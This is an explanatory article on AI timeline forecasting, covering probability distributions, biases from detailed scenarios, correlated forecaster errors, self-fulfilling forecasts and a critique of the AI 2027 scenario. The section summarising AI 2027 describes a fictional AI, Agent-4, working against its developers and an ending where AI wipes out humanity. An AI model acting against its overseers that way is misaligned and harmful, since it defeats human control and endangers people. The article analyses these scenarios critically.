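# Why AI forecasts that allow only one future are dangerous, and how to forecast with several futures open

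## What does it mean for an AI forecast to leave no alternative open?

AI forecasting means estimating when artificial intelligence will reach some level of ability and what will follow. Companies, governments and researchers use these forecasts to decide what to build, regulate and study. Forecasters focus mostly on two milestones. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people across nearly all cognitive work. Transformative AI is AI with effects on the scale of a whole civilisation, such as doubling the pace of technological progress. Forecasters call a person's view of when such a milestone will arrive a timeline. A timeline is properly a probability distribution, with chances spread over many possible dates and perhaps a share for "never", rather than a single date.

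The date in an AI forecast depends heavily on how the milestone is defined. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) cite a 2023 survey of AI researchers in which the median date was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour. The two questions sound alike, but the answers are 69 years apart. Part of the gap comes from mixing up when a capable system first exists, when people put it to wide use, and when the economy visibly changes. A computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 could both be right.

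### Forecasts, scenarios and conditions

A forecast attaches probabilities to outcomes, while a scenario is a concrete story of one way events could go, which its author need not think likely. The introduction to *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), the best-known scenario in this field, describes it as "one of many possible futures". Co-author Eli Lifland explained in a podcast interview (AXRP, *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, 2026) that the team chose what it thought most likely on the big points, then filled in details that it knew were individually unlikely. Even if ten independent details each have an 80% chance of being right, the chance that all ten are right is about 11%.

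A conditional forecast holds only if some stated condition is met. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown. (The term means, roughly, AI so good at research that a company would rather have it and no human researchers than the world's best human researchers and no AI.) Turning that into an unconditional forecast requires two more numbers, the chance of a slowdown and the chance of arrival despite one. Suppose, for illustration, that arrival has a 60% chance without a slowdown and a 10% chance with one, and that a slowdown is 30% likely. The unconditional forecast is then 0.7 × 60% + 0.3 × 10%, or 45%. Anyone who repeats the 60% without the condition is assuming that no government or company will substantially slow AI development.

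### Where the alternatives go missing

Alternatives can disappear from the forecaster's probabilities, the model behind them, other people's reports of them, or the plans people then make.

The simplest case is a forecast that spreads its probability over too few years. *Broad Timelines* (2026), an essay by the Oxford researcher Toby Ord for the research group Forethought, quotes a February 2025 forecast by Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic. Amodei wrote that AI comparable to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" would come possibly by 2026 or 2027, and "almost certainly no later than 2030". He may be right, but his wording leaves very little probability for the years after 2030, and many informed people would put a lot there.

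A distribution can also be too narrow on the fast side. In November 2026 the independent evaluator METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate. Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI accounted for a 1.7-fold speed-up. Less than three months earlier, the chance of a speed-up that large had been below 4% under even the most aggressive distribution from their own model. One such miss proves little, since unlikely events do sometimes happen, but the forecasters took it as a sign that something in their model was wrong and looked for the fault.

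A model's structure can rule out alternatives even when its forecasts vary widely. The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, maintains a model that originally used a single measurement to predict when coding would be automated. This was the time horizon, the length of software task (in human working time) that an AI system completes half the time. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) conceded that this method had "huge weaknesses". Nobody knew which time horizon corresponds to fully automated coding, or whether any finite one does, and people disagreed strongly about whether the trend would steepen. A user could run such a model thousands of times with different settings and get a wide spread of dates, but every date would depend on the assumption that coding is fully automated once the time horizon is long enough.

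In that August update, the AI Futures Project added two other methods, one based on how much AI speeds up programmers and one based on company revenue. All three gave similar dates, which the group found "somewhat encouraging". The November surprise suggests giving that agreement less weight, because each method set the same quantity inside the same larger model, and a fault elsewhere in the model would have affected all three. An omission does less harm when the forecaster declares it. Sarma and colleagues, for example, say that their analysis largely assumes continued investment and scaling, and that they do not develop a scenario of long stagnation.

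A forecaster can spread probability over many years and still be reported as having predicted one. In January 2026 the AI Futures Project published a correction, *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, after articles in *The Guardian*, *Inc* and the *Daily Mirror* implied that its members had been confident of 2027. It said they "cannot confidently predict a specific year". *The Washington Post* had also exaggerated the change in the group's forecast by comparing its old most likely year, 2027, with the new date by which its member Daniel Kokotajlo thought arrival 50% likely. Kokotajlo's 50% date had moved from 2028 to December 2030, a smaller delay than that comparison suggested.

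Plans can leave no alternative open even when everyone's beliefs are sound. In an interview with Ord, *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, Wiblin (2026) remarked that some people in government hold short or broad timelines, but that this has almost no effect on what their governments do. An official may thus consider many futures possible while the government budgets for only one. A researcher may also openly stake a career on one date, knowing that colleagues are covering the others. Ord doesn't object to this kind of specialising, but it is a mistake to treat the chosen date as certain and to let everyone else make the same bet.

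### Reading one distribution

Kokotajlo's distribution from early 2026, which Ord described on 19 March 2026, is a useful example because Kokotajlo is a leading figure among people who expect AGI soon. The milestone was AI "at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks".

The distribution peaked in 2028, making that the single most likely year, or mode. When the probability is spread over decades, even the most likely year can have a low probability, and it is not necessarily the year by which the event will probably have happened. Kokotajlo gave only a 27% chance of arrival by 2028.

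The median was 2030, meaning that arrival was 50% likely by then. The 80% interval ran from 2027, by which arrival was 10% likely, to some point after 2050, by which it was 90% likely. Even this wide range leaves a one-in-five chance that the true date falls outside it.

The forecast is also skewed toward later dates. Its 10% date is about three years before the median, while its 90% date is more than twenty years after it. Some skew is unavoidable, because the milestone can't arrive before tomorrow but has no latest possible date. The AI Futures Project added, in reply to a reader, that computing power and the human research workforce are likely to grow more slowly in later years, which spreads the remaining probability over a longer period.

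Ord also divided the distribution by US presidential term, which is closer to how policymakers think. The running totals in the last column are calculated from Ord's figures.

| Presidential term | Chance of arrival during it | Chance of arrival by its end |
|---|---|---|
| Current term, to January 2029 | 28% | 28% |
| 2029 to 2033 | 35% | 63% |
| 2033 to 2037 | 13% | 76% |
| All later terms | 24% | |

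The most likely year, 2028, falls in the current term, but the most likely term is the next one. This is because the current term had less than three years left, while the next has a full four, and the years just after the peak were still quite likely. The most likely time therefore depends on whether the forecast is divided into years or terms. A government that prepared only for the most likely term would be unprepared for the other outcomes, which together have a 65% probability.

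If someone shortens Kokotajlo's forecast to "four years", the time from early 2026 to its median, Ord thinks almost everyone would take that to mean something like three to five years. That window runs from about early 2029 to early 2031. Kokotajlo's cumulative probability was 28% by January 2029 and reached 50% around December 2030, so the window held somewhere between a fifth and a quarter of the probability. By that distribution, a listener who planned on "about four years" would have the wrong period in mind more than three times out of four, even though the median was quoted correctly.

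Ord imagines a smart policymaker who finally understands the whole distribution and concludes that Kokotajlo has no idea when it will happen, perhaps next year, perhaps six presidential terms away. Ord admits that "no idea" understates the information in the distribution, but considers it a far better summary than "four years". A summary between these two fits in one sentence: there is a one-in-ten chance that it happens by 2027, an even chance by the end of 2030, and a one-in-ten chance that it takes until after 2050.

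All these figures are from early 2026, and the forecasters have since revised their estimates considerably. In April, the medians for this milestone moved about a year and a half sooner, according to the *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). By 10 November, after METR's findings, Lifland and colleagues gave it a 35–65% chance of arriving before 2028, compared with somewhere between 10% and 27% in the distribution Ord described. Even before these revisions, the whole distribution gave people reason to prepare for 2027, but anyone who remembered only "2030" as Kokotajlo's forecast would have missed it.

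### An older version of the worry

The complaint about single forecasts long predates this debate. In *Scenarios*, a 1985 article for the *Harvard Business Review*, Pierre Wack drew on a decade as head of the oil company Shell's business environment division. Wack began with the successes of forecasting, writing that forecasts are reasonably accurate more often than not, "And that is what makes them so dangerous."

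Forecasters usually assume that tomorrow's world will be much like today's. Their forecasts often come true because the world often does stay much the same. But sooner or later a major shift makes whole strategies obsolete, and the forecasts fail "when they are needed most". Earlier successes give no warning of this and, if anything, make it worse, because each one gives managers another reason to rely on the next forecast.

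Wack drew some of his evidence from economics. For more than half the period after 1970, the best-known forecasters of the American economy did well. Their four large errors clustered around recessions, recoveries and swings in inflation. In the summer of 1981, the median of five prominent forecasts was for 2.1% growth in 1982, but the economy shrank by 1.8%. Averaging the errors over the whole period would understate how badly these forecasters served anyone who needed warning of a recession.

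Wack thought that only part of the future was uncertain. By 1973 Shell's planners regarded a major disruption in oil supply as "predetermined". They were sure it was coming, but did not know when or how high prices would go. They wrote two "phantom" scenarios, in which the disruption came 5 or 15 years late, to measure how much Shell would regret having prepared too soon. Wack rejected the "single-line forecast", which lets what planners know obscure what they don't. Kokotajlo and Lifland hold a view with a similar structure. In the AI Futures Project's correction, they say that AGI will eventually be built and might be built soon, but that they are highly uncertain when.

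The argument needs some care when applied to AI, because few AI forecasters assume that tomorrow will look like today. They are more likely to assume that the rate of progress will stay the same or change along a curve they have already drawn. A major shift could prove them wrong in either direction. Progress might stall because it needs an idea nobody has had yet, or AI might begin to speed up its own development sooner than they expected, as METR's estimate suggests it has.

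The case against forecasts with only one future is that the evidence about advanced AI does not yet support a narrow forecast, and that people who rely on a single date anyway will be badly placed if a different future arrives, whether earlier or later than they planned. This is not an argument for expecting slow AI. Ord, whose own median for transformative AI is 2038, worries about colleagues who are overconfident in early dates, but thinks governments make a bigger mistake by giving too little attention to AGI arriving very soon. Nor does the argument imply that all dates are equally likely or that forecasters should avoid numbers. Lifland and colleagues may be right about 2027. Narrow forecasts are fine where the evidence supports them, as when astronomers predict eclipses to the second.

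## How does one confident forecast push other futures out of view?

People usually stop considering a possible future because another is easier to picture, or because the people around them keep repeating one date. They rarely decide to rule it out. Psychologists have studied the first effect in experiments, but there is less evidence for the social and economic effects.

### Why a detailed story seems more likely

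Two things happening together can't be more likely than either one of them. An earthquake that causes a flood, for example, can't be more probable than a flood. Psychologists call a judgement that breaks this rule the conjunction fallacy. In *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, Tversky and Kahneman (1983) found it in judgements about people, medicine, sport and politics. In their best-known example, participants read about Linda, an outspoken former philosophy student who cared about social justice. Most ranked "bank teller and active in the feminist movement" as more probable than "bank teller".

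They also tested forecasts, showing each person either an outcome alone or the same outcome with a possible cause. In July 1982 they tested 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul. Most were professional analysts, and many had used scenarios in their work. They tested 245 Canadian students separately. The figures are geometric means, which a few very high answers distort less than they would an ordinary average.

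| Who answered | Outcome in 1983 | Estimate for the outcome alone | Added cause | Estimate for both together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasters | US and Soviet Union suspend diplomatic relations | 0.14% | Russia invades Poland | 0.47% |
| Forecasters | US oil consumption falls 30% | 0.22% | Oil prices rise dramatically | 0.36% |
| Students | North American flood drowns more than 1,000 people | 2.2% | Earthquake in California | 3.1% |

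Adding the invasion of Poland could only lower the probability, yet the forecasters' average estimate more than tripled. Tversky and Kahneman attribute this to people finding it easier to judge how likely an effect is given its cause than to judge the chance of both happening. A Russian invasion would have made a diplomatic break quite likely, and that higher probability raised the estimate for the two events together.

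Each forecaster saw only one version, so no individual forecaster contradicted themselves. The mention of Poland may also have reminded people of a route to a diplomatic break that the other group hadn't considered. If so, part of the error was that the 0.14% estimate was too low, and the story partly corrected it. A scenario about AI can do the same for a reader who dismissed an outcome because they couldn't think of a path to it. Tversky and Kahneman accepted that scenarios can stimulate the imagination and show that an outcome is feasible, but they objected to using them as the main way of judging probability.

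Part of their objection was that stories make an outcome that follows from a chain of likely steps seem more probable than an equally probable one that could come about in many unlikely ways. The earlier scenario with ten independent details, each 80% likely, has about an 11% chance of being entirely right, while a rival story that changes exactly one detail has less than a 3% chance. The original is therefore more likely than any single rival, even though it has about an 89% chance of being wrong in at least one detail. If each detail is simply right or wrong, that 89% is spread over 1,023 other stories, none of which is as convincing.

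Imagining an event can also make it seem more likely. In *The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event*, Carroll (1978) asked 97 students before the 1976 US presidential election to imagine either Jimmy Carter or Gerald Ford winning. Those who imagined Carter winning rated his chances higher than those who imagined Ford winning. In a second experiment, 93 students imagined a good or a bad season for a college football team. Those who imagined a good season were more likely to predict an invitation to a major end-of-season game, but the two groups' predictions of the team's record did not differ. Asking students to explain the event as well as imagine it had no further effect. Carroll concluded that people judged how likely an event was by how easily they could picture it, which psychologists call the availability heuristic.

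In *Get Real*, Szpunar and Schacter (2013) tested whether imagining an event repeatedly makes it seem more plausible. Thirty students imagined encounters with people they knew, then rated the plausibility of each on a five-point scale. They rated encounters they had imagined four times that day as more plausible than those they had imagined once, both for unpleasant encounters (2.77 against 2.27) and for pleasant ones (2.81 against 2.47). For neutral encounters, the difference was too small to distinguish from chance. The emotional encounters had seemed less plausible than the neutral ones at first, and four repetitions raised them to about the same level.

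Later tests of the conjunction effect have had mixed results. The psychologist Ralph Hertwig suspected that ambiguous words such as "and" caused much of the effect. Kahneman disagreed, and the two tested the idea together in *Do Frequency Representations Eliminate Conjunction Effects?* (Mellers, Hertwig and Kahneman, 2001), where the results varied across three experiments. Chandrashekar, Cheng and colleagues (2021) repeated the test with 1,032 people online in *Frequency estimation and semantic ambiguity do not eliminate conjunction bias*. They asked one group how many of 100 people like Linda were bank tellers, and the average answer was about 10. Another group was asked about "bank tellers and feminists" and answered about 19. But the effect did not appear with a sketch of James, a bohemian college dropout, for whom people estimated 18 Republicans and 15 "Republicans and artists". The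 effect therefore seems to depend on the case. This replication also used only personality sketches, so it supports the Poland result indirectly at best.

In the essay *Burdensome Details*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, used the Istanbul experiment to warn about futurists who tell plausible, detailed stories about the future. He also pointed out that people may correct themselves when they see the two options side by side. Someone reading a single scenario has no second option to compare it with. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in his 2025 critique *The "AI 2027" Scenario*, was also reminded of the Linda problem.

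The comparison is reasonable, but we can't use it to estimate the size of the effect. *AI 2027* has the features that raised people's estimates in the laboratory, including causal links, vivid detail and strong emotion. However, its readers spend much longer on it than the 12.5 seconds that Szpunar and Schacter allowed for each imagined event, and they may check its arguments or come across critics. None of these experiments measured how reading a long AI scenario changes someone's whole distribution of dates. Readers probably give the described path too much weight, but nobody yet knows by how much.

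### Pressure for a single answer

Advisers who see several possible futures may still have to present only one. In *Keep it complex*, a 2010 article in *Nature*, Andy Stirling, who had studied advisory committees and served on them, argued that governments and experts wrongly treat a single "definitive" interpretation as the most useful kind of scientific advice. The article relies on the economist Frank Knight's distinction between risk, which people can measure, and uncertainty, which they can't. Stirling thought that experts who turn all uncertainty into measured risk keep policymakers from hearing dissenting views and leave them open to surprise.

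The article's best evidence comes from energy policy, where Stirling compared 63 studies of the health and environmental costs of different energy technologies. Many gave tiny ranges of uncertainty or none, but the results of equally authoritative studies differed by many orders of magnitude. Together, they could justify almost any ranking of the technologies. An official who read only one study would have seen a precise answer and not known that the experts disagreed.

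Committees can hide disagreement too. Stirling described members spending hours negotiating one interpretation when they could have recorded their different views and reasons. Stirling instead proposed advice that sets out several reasonable interpretations and the assumptions behind each. The Bank of England's Monetary Policy Committee already did something like this by publishing members' differing recommendations on interest rates and their reasons.

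Civil servants may remove alternatives because they expect their minister to want one answer, even when the minister hasn't asked for one. In 1999 Stirling and colleagues mapped how expert advisers' views of genetically modified crops depended on their assumptions. Civil servants told Stirling that such results would be "absolutely no use" for making policy, but Mo Mowlam, the responsible minister, welcomed them when she finally saw them. The evidence here is one participant's account of a single case.

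Someone still has to decide which interpretations are reasonable enough to include, and a list of views without weights can make a fringe position look as strong as a well-supported one. Probabilities help, although Stirling would object that they can imply more knowledge than anyone has. For AI, Sarma and colleagues recommend finding out whether experts disagree about facts, theories or values. An official could then see which disputes new evidence might settle.

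A shared word can also hide disagreement. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues, 2025) describes an "Illusion of Consensus", in which a common term gives a false impression that people share a goal. Researchers disagree about what AGI is and why they should build it, but the paper argues that the term's familiarity makes readers think they agree. It treats the disagreement as a sign of conflicting values that the field should discuss openly. It also notes that some supporters of AGI as a goal avoid this mistake, including a group led by Meredith Ringel Morris that called for research into these disagreements.

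Their claim is about goals, but it also applies to dates. Of three people who predict "AGI by 2030", one may mean a system that passes a set of tests, another a system that can do most paid work, and the third a system that can run a laboratory. A journalist could report this as agreement and leave out anyone who expected a different kind of system or a different order of events. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues show that definitions conflict, but they didn't measure how many readers are misled. Loose language also doesn't explain all the apparent agreement about AI. Sarma and colleagues report that forecasts have moved earlier under several different definitions, and that experts still disagree when the definition is fixed.

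### Errors that forecasters share

Ten forecasters who agree are more persuasive than one, but how much more depends on whether they would make the same mistakes. Sarma and colleagues warn that forecasting communities and AI companies share social networks and incentives, which can lead them to make similar mistakes.

Suppose each forecaster's date is typically off by five years (a standard deviation), with no bias toward early or late dates. If their errors are independent, the average of ten forecasts will typically be off by only about 1.6 years, because many of the errors cancel. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, the average will typically be off by about 3.7 years. In general, averaging *n* forecasts whose errors have a correlation of *r* is only as accurate as averaging *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) independent ones. Here that comes to 1.8, and even a thousand such forecasts would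 be no more accurate than two independent ones. A reader who treats ten similar dates as ten separate pieces of evidence will therefore think the range of plausible futures is much narrower than it is.

Nobody can calculate how strongly the errors in AGI forecasts are correlated, since the errors will be known only after AGI arrives, if it does. But there are reasons to think the correlation is well above zero. Sarma and colleagues point out that single teams or individuals produce most of the influential models, and that independent researchers haven't systematically tried to reproduce the results or look for coding errors. Expert surveys, prediction markets and models based on computing power also seem less independent than Sarma and colleagues suggest when they say that agreement among these methods strengthens the evidence. People who bet in prediction markets can read the surveys and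 the models, and the experts who fill in surveys can read all of it. The RAND review may itself illustrate a newer way for errors to spread, because large language models, which learn from much of the same published material, did most of the drafting. Human researchers directed the work and checked and revised the text.

Forecasters may also agree because they have all seen the same good evidence, and then their agreement should narrow the forecast. Correlated errors can make forecast dates too late as well as too early. For example, forecasters who all assume steady progress could all miss an acceleration.

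### Forecasts that change what they predict

Investors, engineers and officials respond to forecasts about AI, and their response can make a forecast more or less likely to come true. This is called reflexivity. Sarma and colleagues expect optimistic forecasts to attract money and talent, which may speed up development, and pessimistic ones to reduce investment or encourage complacency, which may slow it down.

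The main example is Moore's Law. In 1965 Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, observed that the number of components on a chip was doubling at a regular pace, and predicted that this would continue. The industry gradually turned his prediction into a schedule. By 1994 the Semiconductor Industry Association was using it as the baseline for technology roadmaps, which helped companies, investors and governments coordinate their plans years ahead. In 1996 Moore said that such a trend becomes "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy", because everyone in the industry knows that companies that don't keep up with it will fall behind.

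Moore's explanation also shows how a forecast can crowd out alternatives without convincing anyone. A chip executive who privately doubted the next doubling still had to plan for it, because rivals would. Each doubling that arrived on time then made the forecast look more like a law of nature.

Moore's Law also has limits as a model for AI. Shared belief in the roadmap could help produce smaller transistors only because physics allowed each further step. Moore described a quantity that engineers could count, whereas AGI has no agreed measure. Nor can anyone test how much his prediction mattered, and competition and falling costs would have pushed companies to improve their chips without it.

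A trusted forecast can change the probability it is meant to estimate. Suppose that AGI would have a 20% chance of arriving by a certain date if everyone thought it impossible, and that every ten points of public confidence add five points to the real chance by drawing in money and talent. If a trusted forecaster announces 90% and everyone believes it, the real chance rises to 65%. If the forecaster announces 10%, the real chance is 25%. Only an announcement of 40% matches the chance it creates. The forecaster who announces 90% overstates the chance, but AGI will probably arrive by the date, so the forecast will look right and nobody will see the futures that the investment displaced.

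In *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence*, Andreu Belsunces Gonçalves (2025) uses "deep hype" to mean promises of civilisational change set so far in the future that nobody can check them now. He argues that these promises keep investment and attention flowing for longer than ordinary hype could, and make one future look unavoidable. He relies on theory and on statements by leading figures in AI, so he can't separate the promises' effect on investment and attention from the effect of better products. His argument also fits vague promises better than forecasts like *AI 2027*, which gave dates that anyone can check.

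Attention can shift along with money. In June 2023 Sara Hooker, then head of the research lab Cohere for AI, told VentureBeat that too many people were working on long-term risks, given how poorly anyone could estimate them. Hooker wanted more attention for the models that millions of people were already using. Hooker was giving a judgement about priorities, not measuring what researchers had stopped doing.

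### Do forecasts of imminent AGI speed up the race?

Many people publish forecasts of imminent AGI because they want companies and governments to slow down. Marcus thinks they are achieving the opposite. He approves of *AI 2027*'s aim of stirring a passive public to act, but considers the scenario far too unlikely to deserve its influence. He worries that such stories serve as marketing for companies like OpenAI and Anthropic, which can raise more money if investors believe AGI is near. He also thinks that stories about conflict between the United States and China confirm the fears of hawks in both countries, who then give more money and power to the companies racing hardest. As a result, governments concentrate on short-term measures such as export controls and neglect research into safer kinds of AI, and international cooperation, which Marcus favours, is no longer discussed.

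Concern about race talk is older than *AI 2027*. In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018) warned that a race narrative could encourage developers to cut corners on safety and could raise the risk of conflict, and they looked for other ways to describe AI development that would encourage collaboration. *Killer Apps* (2019), published by the Washington think tank CNAS, argued that the narrative of an AI arms race was both mistaken about the dangers and a source of new ones. A paper on AI policy from the London think tank Chatham House (2023) listed the idea of a race among states as one of four assumptions that needed questioning. It warned that policymakers who won't listen to people outside the accepted view will have fewer solutions to choose from.

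Race rhetoric could plausibly help cause a race. If a government believes that a rival will soon gain a decisive advantage, waiting looks dangerous, and if it hurries, the rival has a reason to hurry too. But Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh also said that race rhetoric reflected real changes. Companies were already competing for scarce researchers, and China had announced that it wanted to lead the world in AI, so the rhetoric may have been partly a result of the race. And if AGI is close, forecasters who keep quiet to avoid encouraging a race deprive everyone else of time to prepare.

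A warning can also prevent the outcome it predicts. *Save 2050* (2026), a proposal for a worldwide prediction platform, says that people who trust a bleak forecast may panic, grab resources or give up, and so help to bring it about, or they may change course and prove it wrong. Suppose, in the calculation above, that confidence prompts caution instead of investment. AGI now has a 60% chance if nobody expects it, and every ten points of public confidence lower that chance by five points. The same announcement of 90% then produces a real chance of 15%. The warning would have succeeded but would look like a bad forecast, and the proposal notes that a platform would quickly lose credibility after repeated "failures" of this kind.

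A widely shared date can also help people who want to make AI safer. Sarma and colleagues suggest that people could use it to coordinate safety research, infrastructure and regulation, much as suppliers used the chip roadmaps. Regulators could aim to have tests ready before the systems that need testing. This works only if people treat the date as a planning target and keep other preparations going, since a safety programme timed for 2030 would come too late for a system that arrives in 2028.

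Neither side has more than very little causal evidence. Marcus doesn't show that *AI 2027* changed any particular investment or policy, and Sarma and colleagues don't show that a shared AGI date has improved safety work. A simple comparison of forecasts with spending wouldn't settle the question, because impressive new AI systems lead forecasters to shorten their timelines and investors to spend more at the same time. A forecast probably makes some people speed up and others more careful, and nobody has measured which effect is larger.

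*Save 2050* recommends wording forecasts as conditions ("if no action is taken, then ...") and presenting several scenarios side by side. A conditional warning can at least prompt action without becoming false. Researchers could test fairly easily whether side-by-side scenarios keep people considering more futures, by giving one group of officials a single scenario and another group several, then asking both groups for the full range of dates they consider possible.

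## What did the AI 2027 scenario leave out, and how has it fared?

Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published *AI 2027* on 3 April 2025. Kokotajlo had left OpenAI the year before and already had a reputation as a forecaster. In 2021, before ChatGPT existed, he wrote *What 2026 Looks Like*, which correctly predicted AI models reasoning in written steps, sweeping export controls on AI chips and training runs costing $100 million. His co-authors were Eli Lifland, who topped a RAND forecasting leaderboard; Thomas Larsen, who had founded an AI policy group; Romeo Dean, a Harvard computer science student; and the blogger Scott Alexander, who rewrote the material in a livelier style. Alexander announced the scenario in *Introducing AI 2027* on his blog, Astral Codex Ten, where he admitted that the 2021 essay had some misses, such as a rise in AI propaganda that never came.

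The new scenario found readers far outside the field. Marcus remarked that even the US Vice President, JD Vance, claimed to have read it.

### From coding agents to superintelligence

The story follows OpenBrain, a fictional American company whose rivals are three to nine months behind. OpenBrain uses each AI system to speed up the research that produces the next one, so progress keeps accelerating.

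| Date in the story | System | What is new |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2025 | Agent-1 | Good at many things, and very good at helping with AI research |
| January 2027 | Agent-2 | Never stops training |
| March 2027 | Agent-3 | Thinks in dense internal signals instead of written text |
| September 2027 | Agent-4 | Better at AI research than any human, with 300,000 copies thinking about 50 times as fast as people |
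| By early 2028 | Agent-5 | Far beyond the best humans in every field |

Governments respond late, and the US government begins to form closer ties with the AI companies in early 2027. China steals the leading American model and stays nearly level, and both countries cut corners on safety. In the autumn of 2027, OpenBrain finds signs that Agent-4 is working against its developers, and the story splits into two endings. In the "race" ending, the company carries on, and the AI eventually wipes out humanity. In the "slowdown" ending, the company reins in Agent-4 and builds systems that people can oversee. Superintelligence still arrives in 2028, and a small group of executives and officials ends up holding most of the power.

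AI 2027 presents all this as a prediction, not a recommendation, and its authors said they did not want to write a self-fulfilling prophecy. They compared the difficulty to that of predicting the course of a third world war. To prepare, they ran about 25 tabletop exercises, in which people play out events in assigned roles, and took comments from more than 100 readers. They also planned to give thousands of dollars in prizes for the best rival scenarios.

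### What the year in the title meant

In a note they added on 22 November 2025, Kokotajlo and colleagues explained that 2027 had been their most likely year at publication and that their medians were "somewhat longer". Alexander had been more candid about the team's differences in his announcement. Kokotajlo's median for the intelligence explosion, the point at which AI-driven research greatly speeds up progress, had slipped from 2027 to 2028 while they were writing. They kept 2027 because it was still his most likely year and "because it would be annoying to change". The other authors' medians ran from the late 2020s to the early 2030s. Alexander suggested reading the story as an "80th percentile fast scenario", meaning that events had about a one-in-five chance of moving that fast or faster.

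The team's writing method may have made the story faster than their own forecasts. They wrote one period after another until they reached an ending, then threw the draft away and started over. Suppose a path has four steps, each with a 70% chance of taking three months and a 30% chance of taking a year. A writer who picks the most likely length for each step gets a story that lasts 12 months. But the chance of no delays is only 24%. Exactly one delay is more likely, at 41%, and makes the total 21 months. A story made of the most likely steps can therefore reach its ending well before the most likely date.

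News reports often reduced all of this to one date, even after the AI Futures Project issued a correction in January 2026. On 12 October 2026, Voss (2026) still reported on a small news site, in *Former OpenAI Researcher Pushes AGI Back to 2034*, that Kokotajlo's median for AGI had moved from 2027 to 2034. The real delay was much smaller, as the correction had explained. The group had also reversed that delay by then, moving its forecasts to earlier dates in April and slightly earlier again in August.

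### Futures missing from both endings

Marcus's main complaint, that *AI 2027* offers no serious analysis of alternatives, is too harsh on the project as a whole. *AI 2027* has supplements with full distributions, and Marcus himself called the appendix on coding thoughtful. He pointed out that every forecaster in it allowed for superhuman coding to arrive much later, even after 2050, and that only one thought it at least 50% likely by 2027.

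He is right about the story that most people read. Its two endings diverge only after AI has largely taken over AI research, so the only alternatives it offers are about what happens after that. Neither covers a world in which AI research stalls for lack of an idea, takes fifteen years longer, or stops because governments intervene early. The prizes for rival scenarios were a sensible remedy, but they didn't help people who read only the original.

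*Thoughts on AI 2027* (2025), a review from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has long warned about superintelligence, praised the scenario and its emphasis on AI improving itself. But it also considered a future the scenario left out, in which people manage to pause AI in time. They would then have to solve the world's other problems without superintelligent help, so peace, the climate and general prosperity would still be worth investing in.

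Marcus also tried to show how unlikely the dark ending was. He supposed that it required eight unlikely events and gave each a 5% chance, which he offered as a generous guess. He then treated the events as independent and multiplied their chances to get 0.05⁸, or about 4 in 100 billion. He was right that a story becomes less likely with every extra step it needs.

However, the steps are not independent. If OpenBrain had an AI that was very good at AI research, its later systems would become much more likely, because that AI would help build them. If the first step stays at 5% but each of the other seven has a 50% chance once the step before it has happened, the product is about 1 in 2,560, ten million times as large as when the steps are treated as independent.

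Marcus's figure also depends on the story's schedule. A system with a 5% chance of arriving in the month given in the story might have an 80% chance of arriving within ten years. If eight independent steps each have an 80% chance of happening, the chance that all eight happen is 17%. That is too high to call "indistinguishable from zero", as Marcus called the chance of the dark ending within a decade.

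Some steps in the scenario may not be needed. In the story, Agent-1 takes 200 times as much computing power to train as GPT-4 did. In early 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, estimated that no leading company had yet done a training run substantially larger than the one for GPT-4.5, a February 2025 model, although they were very unsure. The story also has China merging its AI projects into one national effort in mid-2026, which had not happened by August. By Marcus's method, which multiplies the probabilities of the steps, either failure is enough to rule out the scenario. Yet by November AI was speeding up AI research at Anthropic by more than the scenario had predicted for that date. Marcus's method gives, at best, the probability of one story. The authors' broader claim, that superhuman AI would have enormous effects within a decade, could still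 be true because many other stories lead to the same outcome.

One of Marcus's own predictions failed quickly. He thought agents like Agent-1 would probably spend years as demos that developers were still debugging. By September 2025, as Lifland and Kokotajlo noted, Anthropic's coding agent had annualized revenue of more than $500 million.

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, raised a different objection in a July 2025 essay called *My response to AI 2027*. He pointed out that the leading AI gains almost godlike powers while everyone else's defences barely improve. In the race ending, the AI kills people with engineered diseases, but Buterin expected that technology would by then have transformed medicine and given people much better ways to detect and block infections. He made similar arguments about defending computers against hacking and people against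 manipulation, for instance by giving everyone an AI that works for them.

The strength of this objection depends on how far ahead the leader is and how fast it is advancing. An AI that thinks 50 times as fast as a person does almost 17 years of thinking in four months, so a rival that is four months behind may be no match for it. Kokotajlo has also argued that a few companies will each run perhaps a million copies of one to three top systems, so the AI guarding a hospital might be a copy of the one attacking it. If AI improves more slowly and several independent developers stay close together, as Buterin thought more likely, defenders have time to use what they learn, but *AI 2027* has no ending in which they do so.

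### The curve under the story

In June 2025 a computational physicist who blogs as titotal criticized the original model behind the scenario's dates. The model extended the trend in AI's time horizon and gave considerable weight to an accelerating curve, on which each doubling of task length takes 10% less time than the one before. Titotal argued that neither the evidence nor the theory justified this curve, and that much of the result depended on it.

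Suppose the first doubling takes five months. With ordinary exponential growth, every later doubling takes five months too, so ten doublings take 50 months and twenty take 100. On the accelerating curve, each doubling takes 10% less time than the last, so *n* doublings take 50 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) months. Ten take about 33 months and twenty take about 44. No number of doublings can take more than 50 months, because the curve reaches infinity at that point. Starting with an AI a thousand times less capable would add ten doublings, but going from ten doublings to twenty delays the date by less than a year. A model like this therefore gives early dates for almost any starting measurements.

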